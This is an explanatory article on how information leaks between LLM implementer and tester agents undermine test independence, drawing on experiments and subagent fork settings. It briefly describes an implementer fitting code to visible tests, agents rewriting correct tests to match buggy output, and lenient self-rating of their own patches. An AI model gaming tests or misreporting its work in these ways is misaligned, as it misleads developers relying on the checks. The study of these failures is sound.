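# Information leakage between tester and implementer agents through shared context

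## What makes tests independent of the code they check?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run programs and act on the results. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the usual cycle: the agent splits a task into steps, changes the code, writes and runs tests, and repairs its own failures until every check it can see passes. The same agent then supplies both the software and the evidence that the software works. To get an independent check, developers often have one agent write the code and another write the tests. Information leaks between them when one agent's work reaches the other by some route other than the agreed task description, which can leave the check with very little value.

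The implementer agent writes or changes the production code, and the tester agent writes the tests for it. An orchestrator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, assigns their tasks and passes results between them. Both agents should work from a specification, which is a statement, written before any code, of what the software must do. They also need an agreed interface that gives the names of the functions, the inputs they take and the form of their output.

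A language model's output depends on its training and its context, which is all the text it has at that moment, including instructions, earlier conversation, files it has read and tool output. If the tester's context includes the implementer's reasoning, that reasoning can shape the tests even if nobody intends it to. A fresh context is a new session that holds none of the earlier conversation. But even a fresh session starts from a handoff, which is the message or files that another agent passes to it, and a handoff can convey the implementer's ideas just as effectively as a full transcript. A leak is any path, other than the specification and the interface, by which one role's work influences the other's. An information barrier is a rule or mechanism that closes such a path.

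### An order of exactly 100 euros

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides an executable test into a setup, an input and an oracle. The setup puts the program into a known state. The oracle checks whether the result is right, usually by comparing it with an expected value.

Suppose a shop's specification grants 10% off orders of 100 euros or more, but the implementer's code applies the discount only above 100 euros. The code then charges the wrong price only for orders of exactly 100 euros.

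| Order total | Correct price | Price from the faulty code | Expected value, independent tester | Expected value, tester influenced by the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 (test fails) | 100 (test passes) |
| 150 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |

A tester who works from the specification expects a total of 90 euros for the order of exactly 100 euros. The program returns 100, so the test fails and somebody finds the bug. A tester who has read the condition in the code, or a commit message such as "apply discount above 100", may expect 100 instead. The test then passes despite the bug, and whoever corrects the condition later will see the test fail and may well undo the correction. Experiments are needed to measure how often testers follow the code in this way.

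The influenced test is a false oracle, a test that rejects correct behaviour because its expected result is wrong. False oracles also arise without any leak. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted list and a test that accepts only one order among items with equal keys. If the requirements don't specify that order, the test rejects a correct program. A test therefore detects a fault only if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. Researchers commonly measure fault detection with seeded faults, which are errors they put into a program on purpose.

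Some tests do not need to be independent of the code. A regression test checks that a change has not disturbed existing behaviour, so a tool can reasonably inspect the current program and keep whatever tests pass on it. A conformance test, by contrast, checks the program against an outside requirement. Liang and colleagues stress that the same passing test means something different in each setting. It is a mistake to copy expected values from the program and then present the result as evidence of conformance.

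### A definition

Hold the specification and the interface fixed, and let the code vary. The implementer might write a correct program, a subtly wrong one or a terrible one. If the tester's tests would have come out the same way in every case, they are independent of the code. Language models choose their words with some randomness, so two runs seldom produce identical tests, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions:

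Pr(T | S, I, do(C = c)) = Pr(T | S, I, do(C = c′)), for all programs c and c′ that fit the interface I.

T is the test suite, S the specification and C the code. The "do" is notation from the study of causation, and means that someone sets the program directly and leaves everything else unchanged. In the shop example, c could apply the discount above 100 and c′ from 100 upwards. Suppose 95% of test suites expect 90 at the boundary when c′, the correct program, is in the repository, but only 60% do when c, the faulty one, is there. That difference would mean that information about the code has reached the tester.

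T must be the final test suite, because testers often revise their tests after running them. A tester may start with the right expected value, see the program return something else, and change the test to match. Liang and colleagues warn that replacing an expected value with the program's own output can erase the violation the test was meant to find. Under this definition, the program's output counts as a leak just as its source code does.

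Taken literally, the equality is stricter than most teams need. Source code also shows a tester how to import a module or construct an object, and a suite that differs only in such details is no worse as evidence. A weaker, more practical version applies the equality only to the oracles and the choice of cases. Swapping T and C in the definition gives the reverse requirement, that the code would have been the same whatever tests the tester had written.

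A closely related idea in computer security is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models*. As Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, one security domain, such as a class of users, does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. Formally, purge(α, v) is the sequence of actions α without the actions of any domain forbidden to interfere with domain v. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a by v, the output of a is the same after α as after purge(α, v). For a software team, the equivalent question is whether the tester would have produced the same tests if everything the implementer did were removed from the project's history. Because language models, unlike Rushby's machines, are not deterministic, the version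 for testers compares distributions instead of single outputs.

Rushby contrasts noninterference with access control, which defines security through a mechanism such as permission to read a file. Rushby observes that it is easy to satisfy the letter of an access rule while defeating its intent. For example, if a team bars its tester from the source directory but the orchestrator summarises the implementation in the tester's instructions, the tester is no longer independent even though the team has followed its rule.

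Complete isolation is rarely possible, since the code and the tests have to fit together. Rushby mainly discusses this sort of case, under a channel-control policy that lets information pass only through named channels. In the standard example, an encryption controller, message bodies must go through the encryption device, headers go through a bypass because the network has to read them, and nothing may cross any other way. For a tester, the permitted channels are the specification and the interface. Rushby adds in a footnote that what the channel components must do is a separate problem, and that problem also arises for testers. An interface file may hold only a function's name and argument types, or it may also hold a comment, written from the code, that the discount applies above 100. Liang and colleagues make this point about docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach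 to functions. A docstring generated from buggy code still derives from that code, even if the tester sees nothing else.

### Leaks and common causes

Two agents can make the same mistake without exchanging any information. They read the same specification, and both may misread the same poorly worded passage. They may also run on the same model and so tend to interpret text in the same way. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean makes a similar distinction in computer security between a theory of information flow and a theory of information sharing, and finds that the difficulty in modeling flow lies in treating causal factors properly.

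A common cause can make two agents err together even when no information passes between them. In a hypothetical team, half of the specifications are clear and nobody misreads them. The other half are ambiguous, and each agent independently misreads 40% of those, or 20% of all specifications. If the agents' errors were unrelated, both would misread the same specification 4% of the time. Instead, both misread it 8% of the time, because the errors cluster on the ambiguous half. An observer who saw only the finished code and tests might suspect a leak, but there is none, because the tests would be the same if correct code had replaced the faulty code before the tester started.

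This is why the definition refers to putting a program in place, not just to whether code and tests agree. Agreement has several possible causes, and they need different remedies. An information barrier can stop a leak, but it can't fix a badly worded sentence that both agents have to read or a habit that both learned from the same training. Liang and colleagues note that shared models and shared context can each correlate agents' errors. Sion and April treat it as an open empirical question whether separate contexts are enough or the tester also needs a different model. In their own experiment, it was the fresh context that helped.

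Independent tests can therefore still be wrong. In the ambiguous half of the example, the tester makes a mistake 40% of the time, whatever the implementer does. Independence means that a mistake in the code does not itself make the matching mistake in the tests more likely.

### Three ways a passing suite can mislead

Sion and April call the implementer the builder and the tester the verifier. They distinguish three failures in which every test passes, so the three look identical from outside.

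A shared misreading occurs when code and tests rest on the same wrong interpretation of the specification, so they agree with each other but are both wrong. The discount bug with an expected value of 100 is an example. A single agent that writes both the code and the tests is clearly at risk of this. Sion and April argue that having another agent write the tests reduces the risk only if that agent does not pick up the interpretation by reading the implementer's code, rationale or tests.

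Tests can also influence the code when the implementer fits its program to visible tests, which are those it can read or run. If the job ends once these tests pass, they work as a reward, and many more programs pass a handful of tests than satisfy the specification. For example, if the visible tests cover orders of 50 and 150 euros, a program that returns 135 for an input of 150 and the undiscounted total for everything else will pass. Held-out tests, which the implementer doesn't see until its work is judged, can expose this. Sion and April define the evaluation gap as the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes the hidden ones. A positive gap means that success on the visible tests overstates correctness.

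The third failure, omission, can happen without a misreading or any pressure to pass. The implementer correctly applies the discount from 100 euros upwards but tests only 50 and 150, because it didn't think of the boundary. If someone later changes "100 or more" to "above 100", every test still passes. Omission was the only one of the three failures that Sion and April saw in their experiment. A test can be missing without any leak, so a barrier between the agents cannot guarantee that the tests are complete. A separate tester helps by thinking of other cases, though probably less if it has first read the implementer's list.

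### The human precedent

Engineers of critical software adopted separate testers long before there were agents. The 2004 edition of IEEE standard 1012, on software verification and validation, defines three kinds of independence (IEEE, 2005). (IEEE (2025) published the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, in August 2025.) Technical independence requires people who took no part in development and who form their own understanding of the problem, a "fresh viewpoint". Managerial independence puts the work under a separate organisation, which chooses what to test and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the budget for this work.

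The 2004 text also describes lesser degrees of independence. When a company has other staff check its own software, they may miss an error because they share the assumptions that led the developers to miss it. In the "embedded" form, the checkers work beside the developers and attend the same walk-throughs, so they lose technical independence. An agent that writes tests at the end of the implementer's conversation is in much the same position.

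Sion and April apply the scheme to agents. Technical independence means that the tester does not share the implementer's conversation, rationale or files, and it may also mean using a different model. Managerial independence means that the implementer's control loop does not start, configure or stop the tester. They replace money with incentives. A tester rewarded when all tests pass shares the implementer's incentive for them to pass. Information barriers are mainly a matter of technical independence, but managerial independence also affects them because whoever configures the tester decides what goes into its context.

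Aviation bases its independence requirement on risk. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, assigns programs a level from A to E according to the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA analysis for the US aviation regulator, lists ten objectives that developers must show "with independence" at the two highest levels, A and B, including that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. According to *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, the official rationale is that independence stops a single misinterpretation from affecting both design and verification. The person who creates the test cases should not be the person who develops the source code, though the two may work for the same company.

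That rule is about who writes the tests. It helps a lot between people, because a colleague does not know everything the programmer was thinking. Two agents with different names and instructions can still work from one transcript, so for them a rule about roles achieves little without a rule about context. Holloway and Graydon also point out that DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, so a team that follows the guidance may correctly implement bad requirements. This limit applies to both people and agents. If the shop meant the discount to start at 200 euros but wrote 100 in the requirements, an independent tester will confirm the wrong price.

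## What happens to tests when their writer has seen the code?

A faulty program in a language model's context can influence every expected value the model then writes in its tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, give an example from a widely used Java library. The method StringUtils.equals should return true for two pieces of text with the same characters, whatever type of object holds them. One old version wrongly returned false when it compared a String with a StringBuilder, another Java type for text. The researchers gave the same model each version with the same instructions. It wrote a test that expects the String "abc" to equal a StringBuilder containing "abc" when given the correct code, and a test that expects them to differ when given the faulty code.

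Only the code had changed, as the definition of a leak requires. A single pair of outputs could still differ by chance, so measuring the size of the effect takes experiments with many programs.

### Faulty code as evidence

A tester can often reasonably treat code as evidence of what its author wanted. In the shop example, suppose a tester who has only the specification is 90% sure that an order of exactly 100 euros should cost 90 and gives a 10% chance that it should cost 100. The odds are 9 to 1 in favor of 90. The tester then reads code that charges 100. If code does what its author intended 95% of the time, the tester is 19 times as likely to see this code when the right price is 100 as when it is 90. The odds become 9 to 19, and the tester's confidence in the correct price, 90, drops to 32%.

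The reasoning is sound, since most code is right in most places, but it is useless for a test meant to find the places where the code is wrong. A language model does not do this calculation explicitly, but the arithmetic suggests that a very clear specification should keep the code from misleading the tester. If the odds had started at 999 to 1 in favor of the right price, the same observation would have left the tester 98% sure of it.

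Most automatic test writers see the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a survey, reports that 15 of 20 approaches that generate oracles with language models put the program under test in the prompt, while only 6 include a specification. Zhao and colleagues trace this practice to older tools that wrote regression tests and assumed the current program was correct. The code was the main input in every evaluation of model-written tests that they reviewed, and only one evaluation allowed for the possibility that the code was already faulty.

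### Fault detection with and without the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how many more faults testers miss when they have seen the code. To collect faults that models really make, they had models write ten solutions to each task from its description. The tasks came from three public collections: HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems), MBPP (974 introductory ones) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that draw on 139 software libraries). The researchers ran the solutions against each collection's own tests and kept the programs that returned wrong results without crashing. They dropped any program that failed more than half of the tests, because its fault would be too easy to find. If several programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

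Five models wrote tests for these programs. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned before answering, while GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 (70B) did not. A tester could fix a test that failed to compile, but it could not change an expected value after seeing the program's output. Any difference between conditions therefore came from reading the code rather than running it.

In the baseline condition the tester had only the task description, which served as the specification. In two others it had the code alone, or the code and the specification together. Three more conditions added a prompting technique to the code:

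- **Summary:** the model summarised the code before it wrote tests.
- **Chain of thought:** the model first reasoned about the expected behaviour and the cases worth testing.
- **Chain of verification:** the model drafted its tests, then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them.

The last condition imitated an ordinary coding session. The model received the task, replied with a program, and then got a request for tests in the same conversation. The researchers replaced the model's reply with the stored faulty program to keep the faults the same across conditions.

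Testers detected 25% of the faults when they had only the specification, but about 14% when they wrote the tests in the conversation that contained the code. The table gives each model's drop in detection, in percentage points, compared with the specification alone.

| Model | Specification and code | Summary | Chain of thought | Chain of verification | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
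| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

The paper reports an average loss of 11.7 points for the full conversation, but its five per-model figures average 12.7. Every loss in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level. The highest p-value is 0.031, for Claude Haiku 4.5 with chain of verification. For the full conversation, p-values range from 0.018 for Llama to less than 0.0001 for the two GPT models. Konstantinou and colleagues call the isolated condition "test-driven", although it differs from the others in what the tester saw, not in whether the tests came first.

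The specification barely helped testers who had also seen the code. Testers with the code alone lost 15.1 points on average, and those with both lost 13.2. The 1.9-point gain was not significant for any model (p between 0.16 and 0.79). It may still be real, because the researchers used a significance test for unrelated samples even though every condition used the same faulty programs, and a paired test would probably have been more sensitive. But the gain is far smaller than the odds calculation predicts for a clear specification. Part of the reason may be that the faults come from tasks a model had already got wrong, so the specifications may be unclear at the points that matter.

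Summarising the code first was no better than just reading it. A summary of a faulty program describes what the program does, including the fault, like the docstrings written from buggy code that Liang and colleagues warn about. But the model in this condition had also read the code, so the result does not show how a summary alone would affect a tester.

Extra reasoning did not prevent the loss either. With chain of thought, GPT-4.1-mini did worse than in any other condition in the table. Built-in reasoning made little difference. In the full conversation, GPT-5-mini, which used reasoning, lost 13.6 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not, lost 13.8.

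To test whether the code is more useful when the specification is poor, the researchers repeated the experiment on MBPP with three weakened versions of each task description, which left out information, used vaguer words or changed the formatting. Testers who had only a weakened description still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than testers who had both the description and the code. MBPP's exercises are simple and familiar, though, so a model can often guess what a task is about from a few words. It would have to guess much more from a vague description of a company's billing rules.

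These percentages don't apply directly to everyday work. The tasks are small and self-contained, and most of the five models are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. The researchers kept only faulty programs and chose the subtlest fault for each task, so the figures don't measure what a tester gains or loses by seeing correct code. The isolated testers still missed about three quarters of the faults. Some of those misses may come from shared misreadings of an unclear specification.

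### Reaching a fault and recognising it

A tester could miss faults because it writes too few tests, its tests never reach the faulty lines, or it expects the wrong result. Konstantinou and colleagues found little support for the first two explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain of verification and 4,374 from the specification alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, was nearly the same in most conditions. For GPT-5-mini, it was 96.6% with the specification alone and 96.7% with the code added.

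The researchers distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the correct one give different outputs for the values it checks. To detect the fault, the test must also expect the correct output. In the shop example, any test with an order of exactly 100 euros triggers the discount bug, but only one that expects a price of 90 euros detects it.

Testers who saw only the specification had the highest detection rates, but often the lowest triggering rates. Testers who had seen the code triggered the fault at least as often, but seem to have written the wrong expected value more often. This fits the idea that seeing the code helps testers choose inputs but makes their expected values less reliable. The benefit has to be weighed separately from the harm. The researchers did not check the expected values one by one, so the errors are inferred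 from the gap between the two rates.

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) took methods and tests from 24 Java projects and asked models whether a given assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result, was correct. In one comparison, every assertion was correct, but the model saw either the original method or a copy with a deliberately introduced fault. When shown the whole surrounding class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the assertions alongside correct code and 47% alongside faulty code. GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, accepted 92% and 65%. When GPT-5-mini saw only the method and the start of the test, it accepted 81% and 62%, so seeing the rest of the class raised its acceptance by 11 percentage points when the code was correct but by only 3 when it was faulty.

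In the 2024 experiment, the researchers also tried two simple remedies on GPT-4o-mini: asking it to summarise the method first, and warning it that the code might be buggy. Neither changed the pattern, so a team probably can't protect its tester just by telling it to be sceptical. Descriptive names had a clearer effect. Accuracy fell by up to 15.4 points when the researchers replaced the names of tests and variables with labels such as "test0" and "var0". A name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath" describes the intended behaviour, so the model doesn't have to rely on the code alone.

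If the problem is in the oracles, coverage will not reveal it, because a test can execute a faulty line and then assert its wrong result. Zhao and colleagues studied this using 318 real bugs from large Java projects. Eleven models wrote more than 100,000 tests from the faulty and corrected versions of each method, without a separate specification. When the tests came from corrected code, models whose tests covered more branches also caught more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. When the tests came from faulty code, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was weak in every analysis. The number of tests was also a poor predictor of bug detection. A team that judges its tester by coverage could therefore see high coverage even though the tests assert the buggy behaviour.

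### Results where the code did little harm

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of the question, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, and their results are more mixed. They gave 11 models 470 tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and APPS collections, with five combinations of specification and code. They measure accuracy as the share of tests that pass on the correct program, and count a fault as detected if at least one of those passing tests fails on the faulty program. The table shows averages over the three collections. The faults are in the same programs that the testers given faulty code had seen.

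| What the tester had | Accurate tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 72% | 69% |
| Specification and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Specification and faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 42% |

Here, adding faulty code to the specification lowered fault detection by only about 6 points, and adding the specification to faulty code raised it by 21. Some models did no worse when they also saw the faulty code. Claude 3 Sonnet detected slightly more faults with it on all three collections, for example 98% against 93% on HumanEval. GPT-4's results hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku improved from 26% to 68% on HumanEval, although its score with the specification alone was unusually low.

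Accuracy, however, fell for all of these models, and for Claude 3 Sonnet on MBPP it dropped from 69% to 49%. On average, 47% of the tests that models wrote when shown faulty code were accurate, with or without the specification. The two measures can diverge because one correct test is enough to detect a fault, however many incorrect tests are in the suite. In practice, though, somebody has to deal with the incorrect ones. If one test expects 90 euros and another expects 100, the suite has technically caught the discount bug, but an agent that trusts the wrong test may change the correct one to match it.

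The choice of faults probably explains much of the remaining disagreement with the 2026 experiment. Huang and colleagues picked a faulty program at random for each task, and testers with only the specification found 69% of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues picked the program that failed the fewest tests, and the same kind of tester found 25%. An obvious fault shows up for many inputs, so a tester can get several expected values wrong and still catch it. A subtle fault may show up for only one input, so the tester has to get that expected value right to catch it.

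Huang and colleagues also found that models were still misled by programs they had written themselves, but less than by code from elsewhere. The average difference in accuracy between correct and faulty code was 8.5 points for a model's own code and 17.1 points for other code. Individual models varied a lot, and some did worse with their own code.

### Real bugs and larger projects

Tests for real projects are much harder to write, so detection rates are low. Huang and colleagues tried almost 1,000 bugs from public Python repositories but could use only 41, because the models produced no correct tests for most of the others. On those 41, with no specification, testers caught 35% of the bugs when they saw the repaired code and 31% when they saw the buggy code. If only suites with no wrong tests count, the figures are 13.5% and 7.1%. The paper's headline claim that faulty code reduces real-world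 detection by 47% comes from this second pair. Neither pair is a precise estimate, because the bugs were so few and were selected in this way.

In *DISTINCT*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four tools on 481 faulty Java methods, 441 from real projects and 40 from QuixBugs, a collection of small programs with one-line bugs. The tools were a plain language model, two test generators built on it, and EvoSuite, an older tool that derives its expected values from the program's behaviour. Without descriptions of what the methods should do, none of the tools detected any faults. When the researchers added descriptions and left the faulty code in view, the three tools based on a language model detected about 40% of the QuixBugs faults but only 1.4% of those from real projects. Engineers had written these descriptions from the repaired methods, including the main steps of their logic, so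 the descriptions were more helpful than an ordinary specification would be. The 1.4% figure is low partly because only about a quarter of the tests for real projects compiled.

Their own system, DISTINCT, provides some evidence in favour of showing the code. It compares the branches of the code with the description and corrects the tests where the two disagree. On the real projects it detected 3.4% of the faults. Removing the code from this comparison step reduced detection by about 27%, but that was a drop of only a few faults, from roughly 15 to 11. The part of the system that drafts the tests also received the faulty code in both versions, so the experiment never tried a fully isolated tester.

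Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) provide the evidence closest to everyday development in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They took 145 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They seeded small faults into the changed functions and kept those that the project's existing tests missed but some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and wrote a test for each fault.

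Of 16,416 tests, 2,482 enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 626 revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The rest had the same result on both versions. Across projects, 8% to 17% of tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one SciPy example, the seeded fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that the call should raise that error.

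Both the code and feedback from test runs influenced these tests. The model could run each test and revise it up to six times until it passed on the faulty program, which is how many such tools work. The 626 revealing tests were still failing when the attempts ran out, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. Charoosaei and colleagues also did not include a condition where the tester could not see the code, so their figures show how often a common workflow writes a fault into the tests, but not how many of those cases an information barrier would prevent.

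To measure how long the damage lasts, the researchers carried each fault and its test forward through the project's later pull requests. By the end, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code, and nearly all the others dropped out only because someone had rewritten that code. The developers' own tests later exposed the fault in fewer than 8% of cases in Qiskit and pandas, and in 36% of cases in SciPy.

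## What does a tester inherit from the conversation and the orchestrator?

A tester can learn what the code does without opening a source file, because other agents describe the code. These descriptions may appear in a shared conversation, a task message, a later note from another agent, or an instruction file that every agent in the project loads.

Designers of agent teams were already making different choices in 2023 about what a tester receives. In *ChatDev* (Qian and colleagues, 2023), agents with job titles such as programmer and tester talk in pairs through a chain of phases, and the code from one phase enters the next phase's conversation. In *MetaGPT* (Hong and colleagues, 2023), agents publish messages and documents to a shared pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds it needs. *AgentCoder* (Dong Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives its test designer the coding task but not the program,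 and a separate component runs the tests and sends failures back to the programmer. With today's coding tools, the user can often choose what the tester receives. If the user doesn't choose, a model or a default setting decides.

### One conversation, two roles

In the simplest arrangement, an agent writes the discount code and the user then tells it to act as a tester in the same session. The earlier context stays in place, so the model still has the code, its reasons for applying the discount above 100 euros, and any earlier remark that the function works. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic recommends staying in the main conversation when phases such as planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context. This saves time but also exposes the tester to all of the implementer's reasoning.

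In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, testers working in the conversation that contained the code missed about as many faults as testers given the specification and code in a new prompt. The harm may therefore come mostly from the code itself. Research on code review gives some idea of whether the conversation adds to that harm, although reviewers judge finished work and don't have to work out expected results as testers do.

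Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to fix problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in open-source projects, and then to rate their own patches for correctness from 0 to 10. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in a later turn of the conversation, or in a new context where the patch appeared in the user's message. The projects' tests determined which patches were correct.

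The researchers measured how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. Most of the undeserved points went to incorrect patches. The bias depended on where the patch stood in the conversation, and telling the model that it had written a patch did not by itself cause it. The effect was weaker or absent when somebody else had written the code. Allowing more hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

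An AUROC of 0.99 also means that the incorrect patches were easy to recognise, so the result may not apply to subtle faults such as a wrong boundary. Still, it suggests caution about the comparison by Konstantinou and colleagues. They replaced the model's reply with a stored faulty program, which may have hidden part of the conversation's effect if models are most lenient towards code they have just written. However, Huang and colleagues found that models writing tests were misled less by their own programs than by other code. The question remains open because none of these experiments had a model write tests for its own fresh mistakes both inside and outside the original conversation.

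*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared fresh and same-session review more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed the work three times under each of four conditions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of reported problems that match planted errors with the share of planted errors that the reviewer found.

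| Review | What the reviewer had | F1, all work | F1, code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | Whole conversation | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Same session, second review | Whole conversation and the first review | 21.7 | 31.9 |
| Fresh session with the request | Original request and the finished work | 23.8 | 34.1 |
| Fresh session without the request | Finished work only | 28.6 | 40.7 |

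A fresh reviewer given only the finished work did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review was not significant (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper, which used only the first of the three runs, reported a clear advantage over both. Song later excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model. With that run included, the advantage over a single review would have been significant (p = 0.043).

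Language also confounds the comparison. The work was in Korean, and the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean while the fresh ones wrote in English. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program compared the reviews with a Korean list of errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores. The net effect could favor either group.

Song points out in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) that the fresh reviewer with only the finished work lacked the original request as well as the conversation. Comparing reviewers who both had the request better isolates the effect of the conversation. In that comparison, the fresh reviewer scored lower, 23.8 against 27.1, though Song did not test that difference and the language problem remains. An isolated tester has the request but not the work, the opposite of what the best reviewer in this experiment had, so Song's results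 are weak evidence about isolated testers in either direction.

### Subagents that start with a copy of the conversation

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for a particular task. It has its own context, but many tools can copy the parent's conversation into that context when it starts. They often call this a fork, though the word does not always mean the same thing, even within one tool.

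| Tool | How a subagent normally starts | What "fork" means |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fresh context with a task message, though Claude can choose a fork instead | A forked subagent has a copy of the conversation, but a skill marked `context: fork` runs without it |
| Codex | With a copy of the conversation, according to users who examined the software | The setting `fork_turns` controls how much of the conversation to copy |
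| Deep Agents | Fresh context with a task description | A subagent in "fork" mode has a copy of the supervisor's conversation |

A forked subagent in Claude Code starts with the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as its parent. Its tool calls stay out of the parent's conversation, and only the final result goes back. This keeps the parent's context uncluttered, but the parent's ideas can still influence the subagent. In an example Anthropic gave in July 2026, a fork is asked to "draft unit tests for the parser changes so far" while the main session continues the implementation, so the tester starts with the implementer's whole conversation up to that point.

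A fork inherits the conversation, so it needs no briefing. It also costs less than a fresh subagent for a task that needs the same background, because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the shared text. As of November 2026, Anthropic has fork mode on by default, which lets Claude start a fork without being asked. Setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_FORK_SUBAGENT` to 0 prevents this, though users can still start a fork with `/subtask`. In a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions, the setting `context: fork` instead runs the skill in a subagent without the conversation history. A developer who wants isolation can easily confuse this setting with fork mode.

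The official *Subagents* guide for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lists settings that a subagent takes from its parent, such as the model and access limits, but does not mention conversation history. In the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, one user noticed that a machine running 360 subagents from a long conversation had consumed 2.6 times as much as one running 352 subagents from a new session. Another user had Codex examine its own source code and reported that `fork_turns` defaults to "all" and that the copied history omits the model's reasoning and the records of its tool calls.

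The developers of Trellis, a third-party tool that supplies instructions to coding agents, report the same default but say the copied history does include earlier calls to start subagents. They found this out when a subagent read its parent's instruction to wait for subagents, applied it to itself and got stuck waiting.

Both Trellis and the forum's suggested configuration tell Codex to set `fork_turns` to "none" as a rule. Trellis does this to prevent the waiting bug, and the forum user does it to reduce costs. Neither offers evidence about test quality. The forum user also notes that Codex has no setting to change the default, so the rule is only an instruction the model is supposed to follow.

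OpenAI's multi-agent API has the same parameter. OpenAI tells the root agent, which is the orchestrator, that it can decide how much context to pass on, and the sample call copies all of it. OpenAI also suggests using subagents to write "independent test suites". Here, "independent" means that agents can write the suites in parallel, which is much weaker than independence from the code.

Deep Agents, an open framework from LangChain, has two modes that determine what context a subagent receives. In the default "isolated" mode, the subagent receives only the task description that its supervisor writes. In "fork" mode, it receives the supervisor's entire state, including the conversation history, with the task description added at the end as a user message. "Isolated" is the better setting for a conformance tester, but the supervisor could still leak information through the task description.

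### A fresh tester with a message from an informed orchestrator

In Claude Code, too, an ordinary subagent starts without the conversation or the files that Claude has read, and works from a task message that Claude writes. Even when the user names the subagent directly, the user's message goes to Claude, which decides how to word the task. When subagents work one after another, each returns its results to Claude, which passes on the context it considers relevant. If the tester runs after the implementer, Claude, as orchestrator, writes the tester's task with information about the code already in its context.

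Suppose the orchestrator in the shop example has read the faulty code and starts a fresh tester with this message:

> Discount for orders over 100 is done, please add tests.

The message conveys the bug even though it contains no code. "Over 100" excludes an order of exactly 100 euros, so a tester who takes the wording literally will expect the full price for that order. "Is done" suggests that the program works and that good tests should pass. The message also omits the specification, so a tester who needs to know the size of the discount has to look elsewhere, most obviously in the source code.

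The definition of independence can be applied to the handoff as well. Let H be the handoff, and suppose the tester has no access to the code except through H. Then the probability of getting a particular test suite is a weighted average over the possible handoffs:

Pr(T | S, I, do(C = c)) = Σₕ Pr(T | S, I, H = h) × Pr(H = h | S, I, do(C = c))

Here T, S, I and C are the test suite, specification, interface and code, as before. The code appears only in the last factor, the probability of each handoff. The tests are independent of the code if that probability is the same whatever the code does. But if the handoff changes with the code, the tests can change too, even though the tester never sees the code.

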